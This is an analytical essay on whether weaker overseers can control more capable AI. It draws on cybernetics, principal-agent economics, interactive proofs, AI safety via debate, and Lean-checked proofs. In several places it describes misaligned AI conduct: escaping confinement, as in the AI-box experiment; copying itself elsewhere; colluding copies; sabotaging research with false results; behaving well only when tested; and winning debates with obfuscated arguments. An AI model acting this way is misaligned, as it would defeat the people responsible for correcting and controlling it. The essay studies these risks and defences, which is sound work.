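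The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent either party is. HaltHarm can be a few lines long with no intelligence at all, and no designer, however intelligent, could write Harm. The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program is also true of an ordinary laptop, if we ignore its memory limits. The theorem therefore can't show that a *less intelligent* party must lose control, and it would hold whether the system's skills were even or uneven.

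### Counting responses

Another argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby described regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. This table has eight disturbances and two responses:

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
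| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |
| 7 | g | h |
| 8 | h | g |

No outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gives the same response, all eight outcomes will occur. It can reduce these to four (a, c, e and g) by answering odd-numbered disturbances with A and even-numbered ones with B. Four is the minimum. With only two columns, each outcome can result from at most two disturbances, so eight disturbances need at least four outcomes.

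In general, a regulator with R responses to D disturbances can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than D/R kinds. This is the *law of requisite variety*. If *a* is the only acceptable outcome, our regulator succeeds against only two of the eight disturbances. If *a*, *c*, *e* and *g* are all acceptable, it has complete control, because the law sets a minimum number of kinds of outcome but doesn't limit how good or bad they are.

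Suppose that the disturbances are the actions of an AI system and the regulator is its overseer. The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in a column, but a veto violates this assumption. If response B is "block the action", then every entry in that column is "nothing happens", and an overseer with only a few responses can get that outcome even if the system can do a million different things. Ashby allowed for such repetition. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to D/(*k*R). With our eight disturbances and two responses, *k* = 4 is enough to allow a single outcome.

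A veto has to work, and an overseer who blocks everything gets no benefit from the system. To block only harmful actions, the overseer must be able to tell them from the others. A second form of Ashby's law applies here: a regulator can't remove more variety than the information it receives and passes on allows.

The overseer can also limit what the system can do. If the system has two possible actions and the overseer has two responses, the minimum number of outcomes is 2/2, or one. In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed restricting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers, which Alfonseca and colleagues mention as a possible defence against manipulation. This restriction helps less if people keep asking questions, because 20 such answers can form more than a million sequences.

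Sometimes there are fewer disturbances than there seem to be. Three dangers that can each be present or absent give eight combinations. If the third occurs exactly when the first does, only four are possible, and two responses might reduce these to two outcomes. An overseer who learns which of a system's actions occur together can therefore gain control without any new responses.

This proof also doesn't refer to intelligence. Variety in Ashby's law is the number of possibilities, so a storm has a lot of it and a genius who can only answer yes or no has very little. Intelligence matters indirectly if it allows a system to find actions that the overseer left out of the table. Uneven skills matter too, since a system with a thousand ways to prove a theorem but only two ways to move money may be easy to control where money is concerned.

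### Does an overseer need a model of the system?

A later theorem seems to support a stronger conclusion. Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that regulating a system successfully requires a model of it. If an overseer had to model a mind greater than its own, control might well be impossible.

They proved something much weaker. They measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcomes vary least. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state of the system and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's possible responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it could just as well always use one of them.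 The simplest optimal regulator thus has a fixed response to each state, which is all that "model" means here.

In the table above, the rule "A if odd, B if even" is a model in this sense, although it depends only on whether a disturbance's number is odd or even. A regulator that blocks every action is also a model, and it needs no information about the system. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may be equally successful without being models, though they would be unnecessarily complex.

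In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues agree that the original paper doesn't prove what its title claims. They instead prove that whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment and updating them as it receives information. But these beliefs can be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choice of interpretation.

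So the theorem adds little to the law of requisite variety. An overseer's responses have to fit what the system does, but the overseer doesn't need to understand how the system thinks. Like the law, the proof involves no measure of intelligence, and uneven skills would not change the proof.

### Predicting a better player

The novelist Vernor Vinge found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the problem more exactly, using the chess computer Deep Blue: if you knew where it would move in every position, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves without a machine's help, but they could be increasingly confident that it would win.

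People can predict the result of a game better than the moves that lead to it. Suppose you think Deep Blue is equally likely to make any of 20 legal moves, and a second player chooses among the same moves at random. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. A move that looks bad to you is probably a blunder if the random player made it, but if Deep Blue made it, you have probably missed its purpose.

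An overseer can control a system without predicting its every move. Predicting the result is more useful, but if the overseer can predict only that the system will achieve its goals, those goals must be acceptable for the prediction to be reassuring. To keep control whatever the system's goals are, the overseer needs to know what the system can't do, or have an adequate response to everything it can do.

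In chess, too, greater skill leads to victory only in positions where better play can change the result. A competent amateur with a king and queen can almost always force checkmate against the best program in the world if the program has only a king. The amateur doesn't know where the program will move, but has a good answer to each possibility.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, makes a similar distinction between domains. A novice can't imagine all the strategies of a strong chess program, but knows it won't knock over the board.

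But Yudkowsky warns that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world. For example, a computer might use its own circuits as a radio transmitter. A system might also use facts that its overseers don't know. People in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a solution. An overseer can therefore be wrong about what a system can't do. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, which suggests that such mistakes are a practical problem.

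This argument treats intelligence as skill in a particular domain. It shows that a weaker party can't predict all of a stronger party's moves unaided. It doesn't show that the weaker party must lose, because the outcome also depends on what each side wants and what resources it has. It also doesn't rule out predicting the moves with help. The program that beat KataGo at Go used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, and an overseer with a copy of an AI system could try something similar.

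Uneven skills make prediction harder in one respect. Yudkowsky points out that a system can be unpredictable without being more capable, if it looks for solutions where people rarely look. Such a system could surprise its overseers even in domains where they are more capable, although its surprising moves there would be less likely to succeed.

### Impossible by definition

Philosophical arguments put intelligence into the premises directly. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that humans could not control a superintelligence in any possible world. Shortened, the argument is:

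1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. If humans solved the control problem, at least one human could limit what a superintelligence does.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. That human would therefore be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the first premise.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove. Rudnick considers a fungus that infects ants and makes them climb and bite onto a leaf, where it grows out of their bodies. The fungus is clearly less intelligent than the ant but controls it through the ant's muscles. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences, suggesting that above some threshold only an equal or greater intelligence can impose limits. But Rudnick accepts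 that nobody really knows why superintelligences would be different.

Two pieces of evidence support the premise. In 2002, Yudkowsky played the part of an AI confined to a text channel, and both people guarding him agreed to let him out. This shows only that guards can fail. The other is an analogy with chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game, and Rudnick compares control to a game whose only rules are the laws of physics.

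Yet Rudnick concedes that a person might beat AlphaZero by taking days over each move while the program had only minutes. The laws of physics allow such advantages. An overseer may start with control of the electricity supply, the locks and the only connection to the outside world. One consistent example is enough to refute a claim of *logical* impossibility. A superintelligence whose only output is a small lamp, and whose battery a person can remove, would be useless, but its description contains no contradiction.

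Rudnick also considers two ways humans might limit a superintelligence without outwitting it. They could give a weaker system goals that it would keep as it improved, because changing them would look bad by its existing standards. Or the superintelligence could agree to obey. Rudnick replies that neither is *significant* control, which must last as long as the system does, because a system can change its mind and even a cosmic ray might alter its goals.

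Rudnick is right that consent isn't control, but a permanent guarantee is too strict a requirement for control. Locks and prisons don't provide one, and a more intelligent overseer couldn't rule out every accident either. If "control" requires such a guarantee, we can't infer much from its impossibility about whether the kind of control people use would work.

Other claims of impossibility have similar gaps. The historian of technology George Dyson, whom Rudnick quotes, holds that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. Even if that is true, people control horses without understanding how a horse's brain works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that we could punish an AI for breaking a promise, because it could keep copies of itself elsewhere. That is a serious problem if the AI can reach other computers, but the overseer has partial control over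 whether it can.

Yampolskiy doubts that we could ever verify that a confined AI was harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his view that people should never let an AI out of its box. This worry is reasonable, because a system could behave well during tests and badly after its release. But if verification is impossible, that only gives us a reason to keep the box closed, which helps only if the box can hold the system. Rudnick denies that it can, so the two positions support quite different policies.

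Uneven skills matter most to Rudnick's argument, because "at least as intelligent" treats intelligence as one quantity. On Bostrom's definition, which Rudnick uses, a superintelligence might still be worse than people in a few domains. Someone who used one of those weaknesses to limit it would be better at that task without being more intelligent overall, so the contradiction would disappear. If the superintelligence surpassed humans at every intellectual task, as Good's definition requires, people would have no such weakness to use, though they might still hold the battery.

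## Do less capable people reliably control more capable ones?

People have long managed others who are cleverer or better informed than they are, and that experience is a better guide to control than definitions of superintelligence. But Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

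Hinton's explanation is that evolution made mothers care. According to Zhao (2025), he said a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying and that hormones reward her for looking after it. He therefore wants developers to build AI mothers instead of AI assistants. His reason, quoted by TechCentral.ie, is that you can fire an assistant but not your mother.

But a baby doesn't control its mother in the sense of being able to stop her when she wants otherwise. It can cry, and a mother who cares will respond, but it can't do much about one who doesn't. Harrison Dupré points out in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that many mothers don't feel an immediate bond with their baby and that attachment often develops over time. A neglected baby depends on relatives, neighbours and courts, who are about as capable as the parent.

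So Hinton is describing a stronger party that wants what is good for a weaker one. That might be better than control, but somebody would have to build such a system. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton says current AI systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal people give them. He has given different answers about whether a protective drive would last. In 2025 he expected most caring systems to keep it, because they wouldn't want us to die. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned whether it could survive in systems that rewrite their own code.

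In many other cases, people control someone with greater expertise. Shareholders dismiss managers who understand the business far better than they do. Patients refuse operations or ask a second doctor. Judges who know no chemistry decide how much weight to give a chemist's evidence, and ministers overrule civil servants who have worked on a policy for decades. In each case, the less expert party has a power the expert lacks, such as the right to dismiss, refuse or decide. These powers often fail, but they don't depend on the expert's affection for the people who hold them.

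### How able are the people in charge?

Experts know more than the people they answer to, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent. Sweden has unusually good data on this because its military used to test nearly every man at about age 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the results of 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of the men had become chief executives.

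The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension. Psychologists also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The table compares the median chief executive of a large company, one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets, with the male population:

| Trait at age 18 | Share of men who scored lower |
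|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability (the interview) | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |

The combined score weights the traits by how well they predict who becomes a chief executive. Noncognitive ability gets 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%.

A typical chief executive's cognitive score is higher than 83% of men's, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. If a company's 10,000 employees were a random sample of the population, roughly 1,700 of them would outscore the chief executive. Large-company chief executives had slightly lower cognitive scores than doctors, lawyers and engineers.

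The study reported in Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company* found that, for every large-company chief executive, more than 100 men in lower management had a better *combination* of the three traits than the median chief executive did. These men were spread across all companies. The article slightly misstates this finding when it says that each top executive probably has more than a hundred smarter employees.

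Politicians show a similar pattern. On the same military test, Swedish mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84 above. Doctors, lawyers and academic economists all scored higher than mayors. Owners are harder to study, but chief executives who had founded or inherited a family firm scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than chief executives of non-family firms. Outsiders who ran family firms scored nearly as high as chief executives of non-family firms, so families that hire an outsider may often be hiring someone more able than they are.

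People therefore often have authority over others who do better on cognitive tests. But the gaps are small, and large-company chief executives had higher noncognitive scores than doctors, lawyers and engineers. If running a company depends mostly on noncognitive skills, the chief executive isn't the less capable party at that task. These data are good evidence that someone with lower general intelligence can still be in charge, but little evidence about whether someone who is less capable at everything can be.

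### What it costs to hire someone you can't watch

Economists call a person who delegates work the *principal* and the person who does it the *agent*. The principal can't see everything the agent does, so the agent may earn an *agency rent*, which is pay beyond what the work costs the agent.

Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project. Working hard costs the manager 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The owner can see only whether the project succeeds, so the owner offers a bonus *B* for success and nothing for failure. The manager expects to gain 0.8*B* − 10 by working hard and 0.4*B* by shirking, so hard work is worthwhile only if *B* is at least 25. With a bonus of 25, the manager's expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20, which leaves a rent of 10 after subtracting the cost of the work.

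Now suppose the owner catches a shirking manager half the time and then pays nothing. Shirking is worth only 0.2*B*, so the bonus can fall to 10/0.6, or 16.7. Expected pay falls to 13.3 and the rent to 3.3. If the chance of catching a shirker is *d*, the bonus is 25/(1 + *d*) and the rent is 10(1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*):

| Chance of catching a shirker | Bonus needed | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
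| 0 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |

The owner may also lose by not paying for hard work at all. Suppose success is worth 40 and the owner never catches shirkers. Hard work adds 0.4 × 40 = 16 in value and costs 10, so it is worth doing. But the owner keeps 32 − 20 = 12 after paying for hard work, compared with 16 from offering no bonus and letting the manager shirk. The owner therefore offers no bonus, and the 16 − 10 = 6 that hard work would have added is lost.

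An agent can earn a rent without being a tough negotiator. In Biais and Landier's *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (2018), the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the agent still earns a rent because its effort is hidden and it has *limited liability*, meaning it can lose its pay but nothing more. If our manager could pay the owner a non-refundable 10 before starting, the rent would disappear.

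A more capable agent can take a larger rent and still be the better choice for the owner. In this example, a manager clever enough to reduce the chance of being caught from 0.5 to 0 triples the rent, from 3.3 to 10. But a clever manager may also find the work easier. If 5 is enough to compensate this manager for working hard, then even with no chance of being caught, the bonus is 12.5, expected pay is 10 and the rent is 5. The owner therefore pays less than the 13.3 that the less able manager would cost.

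Less capable people don't always control more capable ones. In Biais and Landier's model, agents choose how complex their work will be. Complex work can produce more, but agents prefer it because it is harder to monitor, which lets them keep more of the return. In a one-period version of the model, the agent must receive a fraction *b* of the return, where *b* measures complexity. If raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the return from 100 to 110, the agent's rent rises from 10 to 33 and the principal's share falls from 90 to 77. Biais and Landier also found that pay in the United States grew faster between 2010 and 2016 in industries where their measures of complexity grew faster, though they don't claim that one caused the other.

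### Are smarter agents worse for their principals?

Economists and AI researchers have argued about whether this literature is reassuring. The dispute began when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how people might lose control gradually. In his scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints. These goals increasingly differ from what people want, and some systems start to seek influence for its own sake. Eventually many systems might fail at once, and people couldn't recover.

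Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents. He said economists have found that agents are harder to control when more of their actions are hidden, when results are noisier, and when the agents are hard to replace or can coordinate, among other things. But they haven't found that smarter agents are harder to control, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which he describes as "infinitely smart", and the rents those agents earn are still modest.

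Hanson's example is a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom. He suspects the child would be better off with more capable advisers.

At least one model is a partial exception to Hanson's claim. In *Wall Street occupations* (Axelson and Bond, 2013), banks may reject the most talented applicants as "too hard to manage", because talented people have better alternatives and so lose less by being fired. If a job is worth 30 to two employees, and their next best options are worth 10 and 25, the first loses 20 by being fired and the second only 5. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be like the second employee, since it would lose little by being switched off in one place.

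In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, who was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. One reader rightly objected that these cases were chosen for their bad endings. To learn whether the gap in ability mattered, we would need to know whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones, and neither side offered those figures.

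Armstrong's more general point, which doesn't depend on such figures, is that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, where a court or a rival will punish serious abuse. Hanson's reassurance applies to AI only if something similar would restrain AI systems.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature and came to a similar view. Most models assume that courts enforce every contract and that the principal knows everything the agent could do. In our example, the manager can only work or shirk. If the manager could also secretly sell the company's equipment, an owner who hadn't thought of this wouldn't write a contract to prevent it. Making the manager cleverer in the original model doesn't help us study this problem, because the manager still has only two options.

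Carlier and Davidson doubted that we would learn much by adding such actions to a model, because the result follows almost directly from what we assume the principal has overlooked. They also thought that contracts with AI systems would probably be enforceable if people were using the systems at all, since people would stop using systems that broke their agreements. This seems too optimistic, because people might not notice the breaches or might depend on the systems too much to stop using them.

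Christiano has said that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents, because ordinary ones could gradually give AI systems a large share of influence even while people grew richer. Suppose AI systems control 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 2%. After about 61 years, the systems control half. By then people are more than three times as rich, so they haven't lost money by delegating, but they have lost much of their power. Economists' models measure the size of rents but don't cover what agents later do with them.

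Hanson replied that anyone can say any theory's assumptions might be wrong, so people who think AI is radically different should have to argue for that view. Principals in ordinary life are often unaware of what their agents can do. He argued that if this ignorance caused a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to model it.

Hanson also said that economists already had models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent, and that these didn't show huge extra rents. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, asked which models he meant, and Hanson replied with links to searches and three papers. Dai found that in all three papers, either only the agent was limited or both sides were limited equally. Carlier and Davidson searched widely and consulted specialists, but found just two papers in which the principal was more limited than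 the agent.

Hanson is right that his critics hadn't produced a model in which superior intelligence leads to disaster. But his own evidence is weaker than he suggests, because economists have hardly studied gaps in intelligence and so can't have found them harmless. The worked example suggests that the answer depends on what the agent is good at. Skill at the job tends to help the principal, while skill at concealment, or at finding actions the principal hasn't considered, tends to hurt.

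### Which safeguards would work on AI systems?

Control over human experts seems to depend on five main things: law, rivals, reputation, similar minds and small gaps in ability.

*Agency Revisited* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2007) shows that legal remedies for breach of duty can completely eliminate agency problems in its model. In our example, suppose the owner catches half of all shirking and a court then fines the manager 5. A bonus of 12.5 is now enough. Shirking pays the manager 5 on average if the owner misses it and costs 5 if the owner catches it, so the manager gains nothing by shirking and the rent is zero. But the law requires evidence and something to take away. An AI system usually has no assets, but its developer usually does. Fines could therefore give developers a strong reason to supervise their systems, though they wouldn't make developers any better at noticing what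 the systems do.

Competition could help more with AI systems than with human experts, because an owner can replace an AI system much more cheaply than a surgeon and can ask several systems to check the same work. But Hanson's list of what makes agency harder suggests a problem, because copies of one system may coordinate easily. Competition also has limits among people. Axelson and Bond show that bankers can stay overpaid even when many equally skilled people want their jobs, because lower pay would give them less reason to be careful with the bank's money.

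Reputation deters misconduct when an agent has a lot of future business to lose. Suppose our manager earns a rent of 10 on every project and could steal 100 with a 50% chance of being caught and fired. On average, the manager loses by stealing if they expect more than 20 further projects, but gains if they are about to retire. An AI system due for replacement next month is in a similar position to the retiring manager, if it has goals beyond its current task. Reputation should work better for AI in one respect, because one copy's bad behaviour is evidence about all the others. Developers can also test a system thousands of times before deploying it, which no employer can do with a manager.

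Having similar minds is the safeguard least likely to carry over to AI. An owner has a fair idea of what tempts a manager, because the same things would tempt the owner. Hinton calls AI systems "alien beings" in Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026), and the strange mistakes current systems make give that description some support. Training on human writing may make their behaviour more familiar, but familiar behaviour is weaker evidence of a machine's motives than of a person's.

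The gap between people and AI systems is already large for some skills, such as advanced mathematics, and will probably become large for others as AI improves. Child monarchs are the closest human precedent for an overseer who is behind at nearly everything. Those who kept their thrones presumably depended on other adults who were as capable as the regent and had their own reasons to keep the child in place. People who fell behind AI systems at every relevant skill would need similar allies, and the only ones capable enough might be other AI systems.

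## When can a weaker party check work it could not do?

An overseer who can't do a task can sometimes check the result without help from a more capable ally. Suppose you want to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8051. You could divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, until you reached the 23rd prime, 83, which divides it evenly. If someone tells you that 8051 is 83 × 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication.

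As numbers get longer, finding their factors gets harder much faster than checking them. Doubling the number of digits makes long multiplication take about four times as many steps, but it roughly squares the number of possible divisors. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second. There are faster ways to factor the product than trying every prime, but no known method makes it practical for an ordinary computer to recover the two primes.

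The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP, and 83 is the evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is known as P ≠ NP.

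Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short, easily checked proofs only for "yes" answers. A school timetable without clashes proves that such a timetable exists, but if a more capable system reports that none exists, there may be no short proof to check. Overseers often need negative answers like this, such as that a program has no hidden fault.

### Checking by asking questions

A checker who can ask questions can establish more. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that seem identical, and a sighted friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who sees the colours will always be right, while one who is bluffing has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰,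 about one in a million.

The colour-blind person cannot see the difference in colour, and needs only to choose at random whether to swap the balls, keep the choice secret and count the friend's correct answers. But the test shows only that the friend can tell the balls apart, perhaps by a scratch, so a friend who called the red ball green every time would also pass.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff developed a general theory of such tests in 1985. In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with limited computing power questions a *prover* that has unlimited power and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover should be able to convince it of a false one, except with small probability.

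A verifier can check a total without adding it up. For example, let g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2, and suppose the verifier wants the total of g over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 2, 2, 3 and 6, so the true total is 13.

1. The prover announces 13 and sends a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is 5x + 4.
2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 4 + 9 = 13, which matches.
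3. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7. The formula gives 39.
4. The verifier works out g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 9 + 30 = 39, and accepts.

A prover who announces 14 has to send a straight-line formula that differs from the true one, such as 6x + 4. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula can match the true one at no more than one of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick. At x = 7 the false formula gives 46, which doesn't match the true value, so the verifier rejects it.

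With two variables this saves no work, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰ cases, and the verifier needs only 100 rounds, one for each variable, and a single calculation of g at the end. If it picks its random numbers from a billion possible values, the probability that it will accept a false total for a formula of this kind is at most one in ten million.

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced this technique around 1990, and Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, and the prover can prove either answer.

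This theorem contrasts with the supposed proofs that a weaker party must lose control. It shows that a verifier can catch a prover's lies no matter how much more powerful the prover is. But the question must have an exact mathematical form, the prover must be unable to predict the verifier's random choices, and the verifier must carry out its steps correctly. An honest prover may also need enormous computing power. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the prover will cooperate, but if it doesn't, the verifier will know that it hasn't received a proof.

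### Debate

Most questions about what an AI system should do have no exact mathematical form. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed extending the idea to ordinary arguments. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this game against each other, and each gains by exposing the other's errors.

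The case for using two systems comes from the same theory. A polynomial-time judge who looks at evidence from one system can settle only NP questions, but with two systems that debate perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Suppose one debater says that White can force a win in a chess game within ten moves, counting both players' moves. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ ways the game could continue. The debaters play out one of these, each choosing the best moves for its side, and the judge looks only at the final position.

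Irving and colleagues tested a simple form of debate using pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents revealed a few pixels to a program acting as judge, each trying to convince it that the picture showed a different digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This is encouraging, but the agents couldn't lie about the pixels, and debaters could lie about most other subjects.

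Debate must also be practical for both the judge and the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) addresses the judge's workload, which can be small. If each round halves the disputed part of an argument, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. In the original theory, the honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many.

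The main theoretical objection to debate is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater may split a false claim into parts so that one part is wrong but neither side can work out which. Suppose debater A argues that a 600-digit number is prime by making 1,000 claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. Debater B runs a fast test and finds that the number isn't prime, so at least one claim must be false. But finding the false claim means finding a factor, which neither debater can do. If exactly one claim is false and B must pick one to attack, B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking correctly.

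In this example, B could ask the judge to run the fast test too, but most disputes have no such test. Without one, the judge can hardly tell an honest debater who can't locate an error from a dishonest one who is objecting to a sound argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, offers a partial solution. B estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of picking one to attack. In our example, B can give every claim a probability of 99.9%. The 0.1% chances of error add up to one expected error, which is enough to reject the conclusion. A can beat B only by showing that one of the estimates is wrong, which A can't do because A doesn't know where the factor is either.

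This requires an extra assumption that true conclusions have arguments which survive small errors in the estimates. If a sound argument needed all 1,000 of its steps, B could give each step a 99.9% chance of being correct and cast the same doubt on the whole argument. Mathematical proofs often need every step. Arguments that rest on several independent lines of evidence would hold up better.

Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what else a developer would have to show. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. Its developer would need to establish four things:

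- the agent has become good at debate
- being good at debate means that it is mostly honest
- it won't become much less honest while in use
- the setting can tolerate some errors

The theory of debate mainly supports the claim about honesty. How many errors are acceptable depends on the job. A company can repeat an experiment that gave a false result, but it may not be able to undo even one leak of the agent's own code.

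All of this theory assumes that the judge can evaluate at least the last step correctly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) challenges that assumption. The researchers had a language model write speeches to a fixed plan of evidence, claims and conclusions, and varied only the style in which the speeches connected them. If a judge's verdict changes with the style, the judge is responding to something other than the merits of the case, and better rules for splitting up arguments wouldn't fix this.

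### Proofs checked by a small program

In mathematics, a computer program can replace the human judge. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its *kernel*, a fairly small program, checks every logical step. In autumn 2026, two companies released very long Lean proofs written by dozens of AI agents.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
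| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Release | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Time taken | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13.4 million | 43.1 million |
| Length of the original human proof | 129 pages, building on much earlier work | about 15,000 pages |

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite systems of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The classification is a complete list of these groups.

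Few people could write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or of the classification, and nobody could realistically read either. At one line per second, without breaks, the first would take about five months to read and the second more than sixteen months. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that when Andrew Wiles presented his proof of the theorem in 1993, expert reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year fixing it.

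The Lean work also turned up mistakes that human experts had missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, as well as many minor errors. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the new proof uses a different argument from the published one.

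Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, checked Anthropic's work. He reports in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that he compiled the code and ran a program called comparator on it, and the code passed. Anthropic had also used a comparator to confirm that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics written in Lean.

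Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, so he borrowed one with 96 cores from Anthropic. This probably made no difference to the result, but an overseer who suspected that a system was cheating shouldn't check its work on a machine that it or its developer controls. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because unknown code could in theory delete his files.

Lean's kernel can't determine whether a theorem means what people think it means. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would pass. A mistake that made the theorem too weak would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a proof of it. For example, if the correct statement had the extra condition that a and b are equal, it would be fairly easy to prove, but the proof would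 establish far less than Fermat's Last Theorem.

Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a line or two to state, but stating the classification takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the agents proved it. The proof is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group, since the theorem would be false if it were. It is weaker evidence that no definition accidentally covers too much, because a longer list is easier to prove complete. Still, a few specialists could read 5,600 lines.

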